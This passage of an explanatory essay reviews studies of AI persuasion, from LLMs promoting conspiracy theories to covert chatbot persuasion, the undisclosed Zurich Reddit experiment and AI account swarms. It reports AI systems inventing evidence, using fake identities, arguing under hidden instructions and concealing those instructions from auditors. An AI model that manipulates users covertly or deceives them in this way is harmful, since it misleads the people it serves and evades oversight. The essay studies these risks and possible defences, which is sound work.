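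The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one LLM to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. With 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, participants would have had about 23 seconds to consider each one.

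Policy debates usually have plenty of true facts on both sides, so an LLM has little need to invent evidence. Conspiracy theories are a better test, because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed a conspiracy theory with each of 2,190 believers, using evidence chosen for that person. Belief fell by about 20%. This surprised those who thought such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs.

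An LLM can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| LLM | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
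|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. Participants rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one, and as containing more information that was new to them. The four newer LLMs had explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

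Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the share of clearly false claims in favour of a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%, and cut the average increase in belief by more than 7 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller increase largely to the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not promote the theory. But their figures suggest that GPT-4o was also less persuasive when it did promote the theory but was limited to true facts. In those conversations it had only 64% of its usual effect, which would account for more than half of the drop.

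An LLM could mislead without lying, for instance by listing suspicious-looking facts and leaving out the context. A reader following Bayes' rule would allow for this by considering how the LLM selected its claims. If the LLM can produce dozens of claims for either side, regardless of which is right, the number of claims is almost no evidence for its conclusion. The individual claims may still be informative, but only if the reader can judge what the LLM has left out.

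These results seem to conflict with those of Fay and colleagues, who found that writers were less persuasive when they had to use false information. Inventing facts fluently may be easier for an LLM than for a person. Truth still had some advantages in the conspiracy experiments. When a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against participants' conspiracy theory, 16% of them changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had before the first one.

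Changes in belief also did not always lead to similar changes in what people would say publicly. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory increased that proportion by at most 8.8 points with any of the four LLMs, even though three of them had raised belief a good deal. People may be reluctant to repeat a conspiracy theory publicly even if they now think it is probably true. A study that counted only posts would have missed most of the increase in belief.

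### Arguing back less

People may also respond differently to AI than to other people, regardless of what it writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote every reply and tried to change the participant's mind, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person and others they were talking to an AI chatbot.

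Participants who thought they were talking to AI changed their minds more. They also voiced less disagreement, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with AI, because they think its opinions are fixed. By not arguing, they miss the chance to strengthen their own position. In this explanation, McGuire's idea that practice in counterarguing protects a belief applies to the conversation itself.

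Three further tests support this explanation. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message that they couldn't answer. This last result may explain why labelling single messages as AI-generated has seemed to make little difference in other research.

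AI can often be persuaded. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people debate controversial subjects with a chatbot that took a position. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. This may be one reason why the debates had so little effect on people, since a chatbot that gives way has less opportunity to persuade. In the other experiments, the LLMs had clear instructions to win.

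Reduced counterarguing can't explain all the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but it complicates the main finding. Although nobody told participants who their partner was, a 294-word reply in under a second is a strong hint that it was an AI. Participants rated the limited AI as 7.5 points more human-like than the unlimited one. If people argue back more with partners who seem human, the limits could have made the AI less persuasive for this reason as well as by reducing the information it gave. Long, fast replies may also leave people too little time to think of objections.

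Researchers could compare these explanations by having the same LLM give long or short replies and telling participants that it is either a person or an AI. If the persuasion comes from information, long replies should be more persuasive than short ones under both descriptions. If it comes mainly from people not bothering to argue with AI, the description should matter more than the length.

Arguing back doesn't always make people more stubborn. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued for their own side against an AI partner. Their opinions became 0.43 standard deviations less polarised than those of people who wrote an essay without a partner. The AI's arguments apparently had more effect than the practice in defending their own view. But counterarguing may still have limited how much their opinions changed, since the comparison doesn't show what would have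 happened if they had only listened.

The ELM's predictions depend on why people argue less. If they are thinking less, weak arguments should gain the most, because thinking would have exposed their flaws. If they are thinking just as hard but feel less need to defend themselves, strong arguments should gain the most. Varying the quality of the arguments in Tomaino's experiments would show which is happening.

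### Personal information

Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each user, but this made LLMs only slightly more persuasive in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. The methods they tested included giving the LLM the person's initial opinion and reasons, and training it on data that included people's age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1.

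One reason may be that any conversation is already partly tailored to the person. When someone objects that a policy would cost too much, the LLM can answer that objection without knowing anything else about them. In the same study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same LLM. The classical experiments, which left objections unanswered, may therefore have underestimated how persuasive a good reply can be. However, the conversations also contained more text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra information from the effect of answering objections.

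In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, a chatbot with personal information changed people's positions slightly more than a standard one did, and it also conceded more. Both sides were most likely to change position after a participant told a personal story. This doesn't show that the stories caused the changes, because people may be more willing to tell them once a conversation is going well.

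### Style and rapport

LLMs are usually polite and agreeable, which could make people more willing to listen. *I understand your perspective* compared LLM replies to CMV posts from before 2016 with human replies that had earned a delta. Three LLMs wrote one reply to each post. Nearly all the LLM replies expressed trust in the poster, while few of the human replies did. The LLMs often used the phrase in the paper's title to do this.

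The successful human replies had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than replies that earned no delta, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity to the poster. The LLM replies were less likely than the successful human ones to do either. Yet when online workers compared GPT-3.5's replies to 100 posts with the successful human replies, in 83% of cases a majority judged GPT-3.5's more likely to change the poster's view.

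This is only weak evidence that a warm manner can be more persuasive than knowledge. The workers preferred the LLM replies about as often whether those replies conveyed trust alone or both trust and knowledge, so the study doesn't identify what they liked. They were also guessing how someone else would react. The human replies had changed the poster's view, or at least earned a delta, but nobody knows whether the LLM replies would have.

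Style and information are hard to separate because LLMs usually supply both. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders. It made more arguments and gave practical help, such as recommending vegan brands. It also agreed with people more often and used more pleasantries. Participants found it more pleasant to talk to, though the human persuaders were better at asking questions.

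*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* uses participants' ratings of their partners to try to separate the effects of information and rapport. When the researchers limited the speed and length of the AI's replies, ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well participants felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points. The researchers conclude that the limits mainly affected information. This is reasonable, but the drop in rapport was still about half as large as the drop in information. Participants may also have rated their partners more highly on everything because they had been persuaded, a possibility the researchers acknowledge for similar ratings in their donation experiment.

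Persuaders' reports of what they did provide better evidence. In about 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts, and were 6.0 points less persuasive than conversations with AI. Persuaders chose their own strategies, so the comparison wasn't randomised, but the result is consistent with the poor performance of the deep-canvassing instruction.

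That instruction was not a fair test of deep canvassing, though, because an LLM has no personal experiences to share with voters, as the doorstep canvassers could. The canvassers also mainly changed how voters felt about a group of people, while the LLM experiments measured opinions on policies. Rapport could matter more for changing feelings towards people, and information more for changing opinions on policies. On CMV, concessions and empathy are associated with more deltas, but they may not be what persuades people.

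These experiments count against the claim that rapport generally matters more than evidence, at least for short text conversations about policy with strangers. They don't show that rapport is useless, because the AI was generally pleasant even when it concentrated on facts, and nobody tested the same facts in a cold or contemptuous tone.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The table shows the effects on those who replied.

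| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than people, whose remaining effect could have been due to chance. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

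According to the ELM, carefully considered attitudes last longer, so if AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them with claims they didn't examine, its effect might have faded faster than human persuaders' effect. It didn't seem to, but the follow-up was too imprecise to show whether the two kinds of persuasion fade at different rates. If the human persuaders had kept a seventh of their effect, as the AI did, about 1.0 point would have remained, which is within the margin of error of the 0.4 points that the researchers found.

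The fall in conspiracy belief that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found had not faded after two months. People who give up a conspiracy theory may seldom hear a new argument for it, whereas they keep hearing arguments about public policy from friends and the news. Friedkin and Johnsen's model suggests another possibility, that people drift back towards their first view once the persuader has gone. Researchers could test these explanations by asking participants at the follow-up what they had read or heard about the subject since. If those who had heard nothing had drifted back just as far as the others, new arguments couldn't be the main reason.

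## How much does AI persuasion change beliefs outside experiments?

Participants in most of those experiments had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. Outside experiments, an AI persuader first has to get people's attention. Its average effect on a population is the share of people it reaches multiplied by how much it changes their beliefs. If a conversation shifts beliefs by 10 points but only one person in a hundred takes part in one, the average effect is 0.1 points.

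### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both parts with a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built a platform resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states by email. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight:

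- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when a conversation already touched on something related, such as jobs or taxes, and then only in a sentence or two.
- **Control (1,106 people):** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Overt persuasion (632 people):** These people also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

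Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The table shows how far opinions of UBI moved towards the side the chatbot argued.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
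| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

With an effect of 0.034, a random person from the covert group would be closer to the chatbot's side than a random person from the control group about 51% of the time, compared with about 60% for an effect of 0.36. The covert effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers registered in advance. The change of 1 percentage point could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

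### Why was the covert chatbot so much less persuasive?

One reason is that many people never saw the chatbot's arguments. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's version of the platform. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to 60% of the covert group, but UBI still came up in only 3.4% of their conversations.

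Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of seeing an argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the chatbot reached. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the covert and overt effects. Even if the chatbot had reached everybody, its effect would have been only about a fifth of that of the overt conversation.

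Timing may explain some of the remaining difference between the overt and covert groups. The overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation suited to UBI within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't randomised, because who was included depended on how people used the platform.

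The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in overt conversations. People had also come to the chatbot for something else, and according to the ELM, people who are busy planning a budget have little motivation to think about an aside on government policy.

Covert persuasion can evidently work when people are paying attention to the subject, so concealment itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give both sides. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

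Some of the overt effect of 0.36 may be compliance. Participants in the overt group answered the same questions just before and just after a chatbot argued with them, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. A later survey would have helped to show how much of the effect was a lasting change, but the researchers cancelled the one they had planned because the covert effect was so small.

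They also found that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings to bring up UBI met more arguments (an average of 1.87 in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third) but were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that extra exposure has no effect. If every argument had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, which the experiment was too small to detect.

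Even though the persuasion was restrained, people in the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations each). They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, but they were being paid then.

A company might increase the effect by instructing its chatbot to argue harder or training it to be more persuasive. But the researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up.

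### The undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView

Participants in the UBI experiment had consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information. CMV's users had not agreed to anything when a team from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on them, from November 2024 to March 2025. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes accounts that posted replies written by LLMs without saying so. Software assigned each post at random to one of three methods:

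- **Generic:** The LLM received only the post.
- **Personalised:** The LLM also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from their posting history.
- **Community aligned:** The LLM had extra training on replies that had earned deltas in the past.

| Who wrote the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
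| AI, personalised | 18.0% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% |

Giving the LLMs personal information about users made almost no difference, as in laboratory experiments. The LLM trained on replies that had earned deltas did worst, which suggests that imitating such replies is a poor way to persuade. However, the other two methods also used a wider range of LLMs, which may explain some of the difference.

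The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. The AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the team discarded 583 because they were later deleted. If none of those posters would have given a delta, the generic rate would fall to about 7.6%. That is still well above the human rate of 2.7%, which might also fall if researchers counted deleted posts the same way.

The AI accounts also replied quickly, usually about 15 minutes after the post, and early replies on CMV do better. The team reports that its results held after allowing for reply time. The software wrote 16 drafts of each reply and posted the one that an LLM judged best, whereas the human average includes hasty replies and clarifying questions.

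A comparison with experienced challengers avoids some of these problems. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98% of users who had earned at least 30 deltas and had since posted at least 30 comments in a year. The generic replies had a higher success rate than 96% of these users.

Some of the AI accounts also invented identities. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Posters may have found these accounts more credible because of the experience they claimed, so the delta rates may reflect the false identities as well as the arguments. Nobody asked the posters later whether their views had really changed.

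The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every reply for harmful or unethical content before it was posted. Replies with invented identities evidently passed this check. CMV's users had invited strangers to argue with them, but the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the users hadn't agreed to let software guess their ethnicity and politics.

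The team told CMV's moderators about the experiment after collecting the data, and the moderators told users in April 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. The team decided not to publish its results in a journal.

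Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie. That is a reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't justify the experiment. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot's aim secret, but their participants had agreed to take part, so they may have been more suspicious than ordinary users.

### How many people would talk to a political chatbot?

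A campaign has no popular chatbot of its own, so it must persuade people to start a conversation with its AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a feature in *Science*, reports that Yale researchers offered 8,000 Facebook users a dollar to discuss politics with an AI and that only 73 did.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8,253 people saw an advertisement for a chatbot, 102 wrote to it at least once, and 73 wrote at least twice. The take-up was 1.2% if one message counts as a conversation, or 0.9% if it takes two. Many of the others probably scrolled past without considering the offer, so these rates don't mean that 99% of people would refuse to discuss politics with an AI.

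In the same researchers' survey experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. Multiplying the 5 points by the 0.9% of people who start a conversation after seeing the advertisement gives an average effect of 0.04 points, or about four people in every 10,000 who see it. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the prices they paid, this would cost about $4 million.

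The table compares this with other ways of reaching people. The rows for advertisements and text messages assume the same lasting effect of 5 points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the source for the text messages, which one campaign's chatbot sent before the 2026 midterm elections.

| Method | Share reached | Effect on those reached (points) | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
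| Advertisement offering $1 | 0.9% | 5 | 0.04 |
| Campaign text messages | 1.7% | 5 | 0.09 |
| Covert chatbot over eight weeks | 51% | 2 | 1 |
| Overt conversation in a survey | 100% | 21 | 21 |

The figure for text messages is generous, because it counts anyone who replied at all. The estimate for the covert chatbot is very uncertain, but it suggests that the larger risk comes from companies whose chatbots people already use. Such a company can influence more people than a campaign that has to find its own audience, even if its effect on each person is weak.

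Chen and colleagues also estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, takes this as a sign that AI has made persuasion very cheap, at least in theory. But the estimate assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The median expert the researchers consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%. At that rate, persuading one voter with advertisements would cost about $7, making chatbots the more expensive option.

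### The case for doubt

Sceptics argue that if AI were changing many minds, somebody should have noticed by now. Tadepalli points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. Foreign governments' efforts have looked weak too. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

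People who do encounter an AI's arguments also hear from friends, journalists and the other side, who can use AI as well. In the experiments, usually nobody argued against the AI in defense of the participant's original view. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Huxiu's article mentions the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's reminder that earlier communication technologies caused similar alarm, much of it exaggerated.

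The evidence on low take-up is stronger than the evidence from elections. A polling error of four points would hide a one-point effect, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. An AI-generated video isn't a conversation, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots. Reports of influence operations include only those that somebody caught, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to catch.

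### The case for concern

An AI company can reach people without advertising, because they bring their questions to its chatbot. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once, but a subtler change might have lasted longer. A company could also favour one political side on hundreds of issues, and no experiment has measured how the small effects on each issue would add up.

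Velez and colleagues reply that people seldom ask chatbots about elections. They cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for a week in September 2026. About 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly, and those conversations could also influence someone's view of an issue.

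Biases from an AI's training could push all its users' beliefs in the same direction without anyone intending it. Tomaino began his research by asking whether people could adopt AI's biases. Their reluctance to argue with AI makes this more likely. In DeGroot's model, everyone would eventually adopt the view of a source that they all consult and whose position never changes, while Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts a smaller shift. Either way, errors that everyone gets from the same source don't cancel out as independent errors would. Huxiu recommends using several AI systems for this reason, though that helps only if their biases differ.

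AI could also influence people by creating a false impression that many independent people agree. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 about "swarms" of AI accounts that keep consistent identities, remember earlier exchanges and coordinate with one another. Such accounts could join a community and adapt to its habits.

People sensibly treat independent agreement as evidence. A swarm of AI accounts that appear to agree independently would exploit this habit, because readers can't tell that one operator controls them all. The swarm could also fake early votes, or help keep group members quiet when they privately disagree with what they think is the group's norm.

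In four months, no CMV user publicly suspected the Zurich accounts of being AI, so AI accounts can pass as people even among practised arguers. But those accounts weren't trying to create a false majority, and having more people behind an argument doesn't seem to make it more persuasive on CMV. Tadepalli mentions a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued against US restrictions on chip exports, and doubts that it changed anybody's mind. Swarms are therefore plausibly dangerous, but there is little evidence yet on how much they change beliefs.

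Undisclosed AI accounts can do damage even if they persuade nobody. People who suspect that an opponent is a machine have less reason to answer honestly or concede a point. Researchers who study CMV data from the months of the Zurich experiment will also count AI replies as human persuasion unless they remove the experiment's accounts. Those accounts earned roughly 70 deltas, if the three groups were about the same size. Other people have presumably posted AI replies that nobody has identified.

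### Detection, disclosure and accuracy

Covert persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in its replies, so outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly send a chatbot the same questions and watch for new political content. When they tested 100 opening messages from real conversations, the hidden instruction made the chatbot bring up universal basic income 23 to 30 times, which an auditor would soon notice. Asking the chatbot about its instructions would be less useful, because one of the two LLMs on the platform did not reveal them.

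An audit could still miss persuasion that depends on who is asking. The chatbot in the experiment argued for UBI when talking to its opponents and against it when talking to its supporters, so an auditor who counted arguments on each side might conclude that the chatbot was balanced. To detect this, auditors would need test accounts with realistic histories and different politics.

They also can't question an unidentified account on a forum in this way. Moderators there have to rely on signs such as accounts posting at the same times or pushing the same points. Requiring proof that each user is human would be more reliable, but would make it harder to speak anonymously.

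Disclosure alone may not make AI less persuasive. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was equally persuasive, to within about 0.06 points on a five-point scale, whether it claimed to be human or disclosed that it was an AI. In Tomaino's experiments, the AI label made the arguments more persuasive. Labels would still let people decide whether to take part and would stop groups of AI accounts from passing as crowds of people, but operators with the most to hide are the least likely to label their accounts.

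A warning seems to do more than a label. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants before they talked to an LLM that was trying to change their minds. The warning reduced the LLM's effect by about 46%, with a margin of error of 12 or 13 percentage points. McGuire's inoculation theory would predict some protection, since people who expect an attack on their beliefs can prepare for it. But if a warning makes people resist good and bad arguments equally, it would also make LLM conversations less effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories.

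Accuracy rules largely avoid that problem, because the instruction Costello and colleagues tested mainly weakened the case for conspiracy theories. Such rules would help less in policy arguments, where a persuader can mislead with true facts alone. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can also ignore them.

### Predicting persuasion in order to persuade

Programs that predict which messages change minds could help people argue better and help developers measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. According to Linch, OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's replies to CMV-style posts, and the replies ranked around the 78th percentile of human replies. Chen and colleagues object to this kind of test because ratings of how persuasive a message seems are poor predictors of how much it changes opinions.

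The same programs can select messages for anyone who wants to manipulate people. The Zurich software did this when it compared its 16 drafts in a knockout tournament. Even a mediocre judge would help. Suppose half of the drafts each have a 15% chance of earning a delta and the other half a 5% chance. If the judge picks the better draft 65% of the time, about as often as word overlap identified the winner in Tan and colleagues' pairs, then after four rounds the winner is one of the better drafts 78% of the time. This raises the chance of a delta from 10%, for a draft picked at random, to nearly 13%.

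This gain requires only writing 16 drafts instead of one, not any new insight into why people change their minds. A moderator could score replies with the same judge, but couldn't tell from a high score whether a reply came from a manipulative bot or from a person with a good argument.
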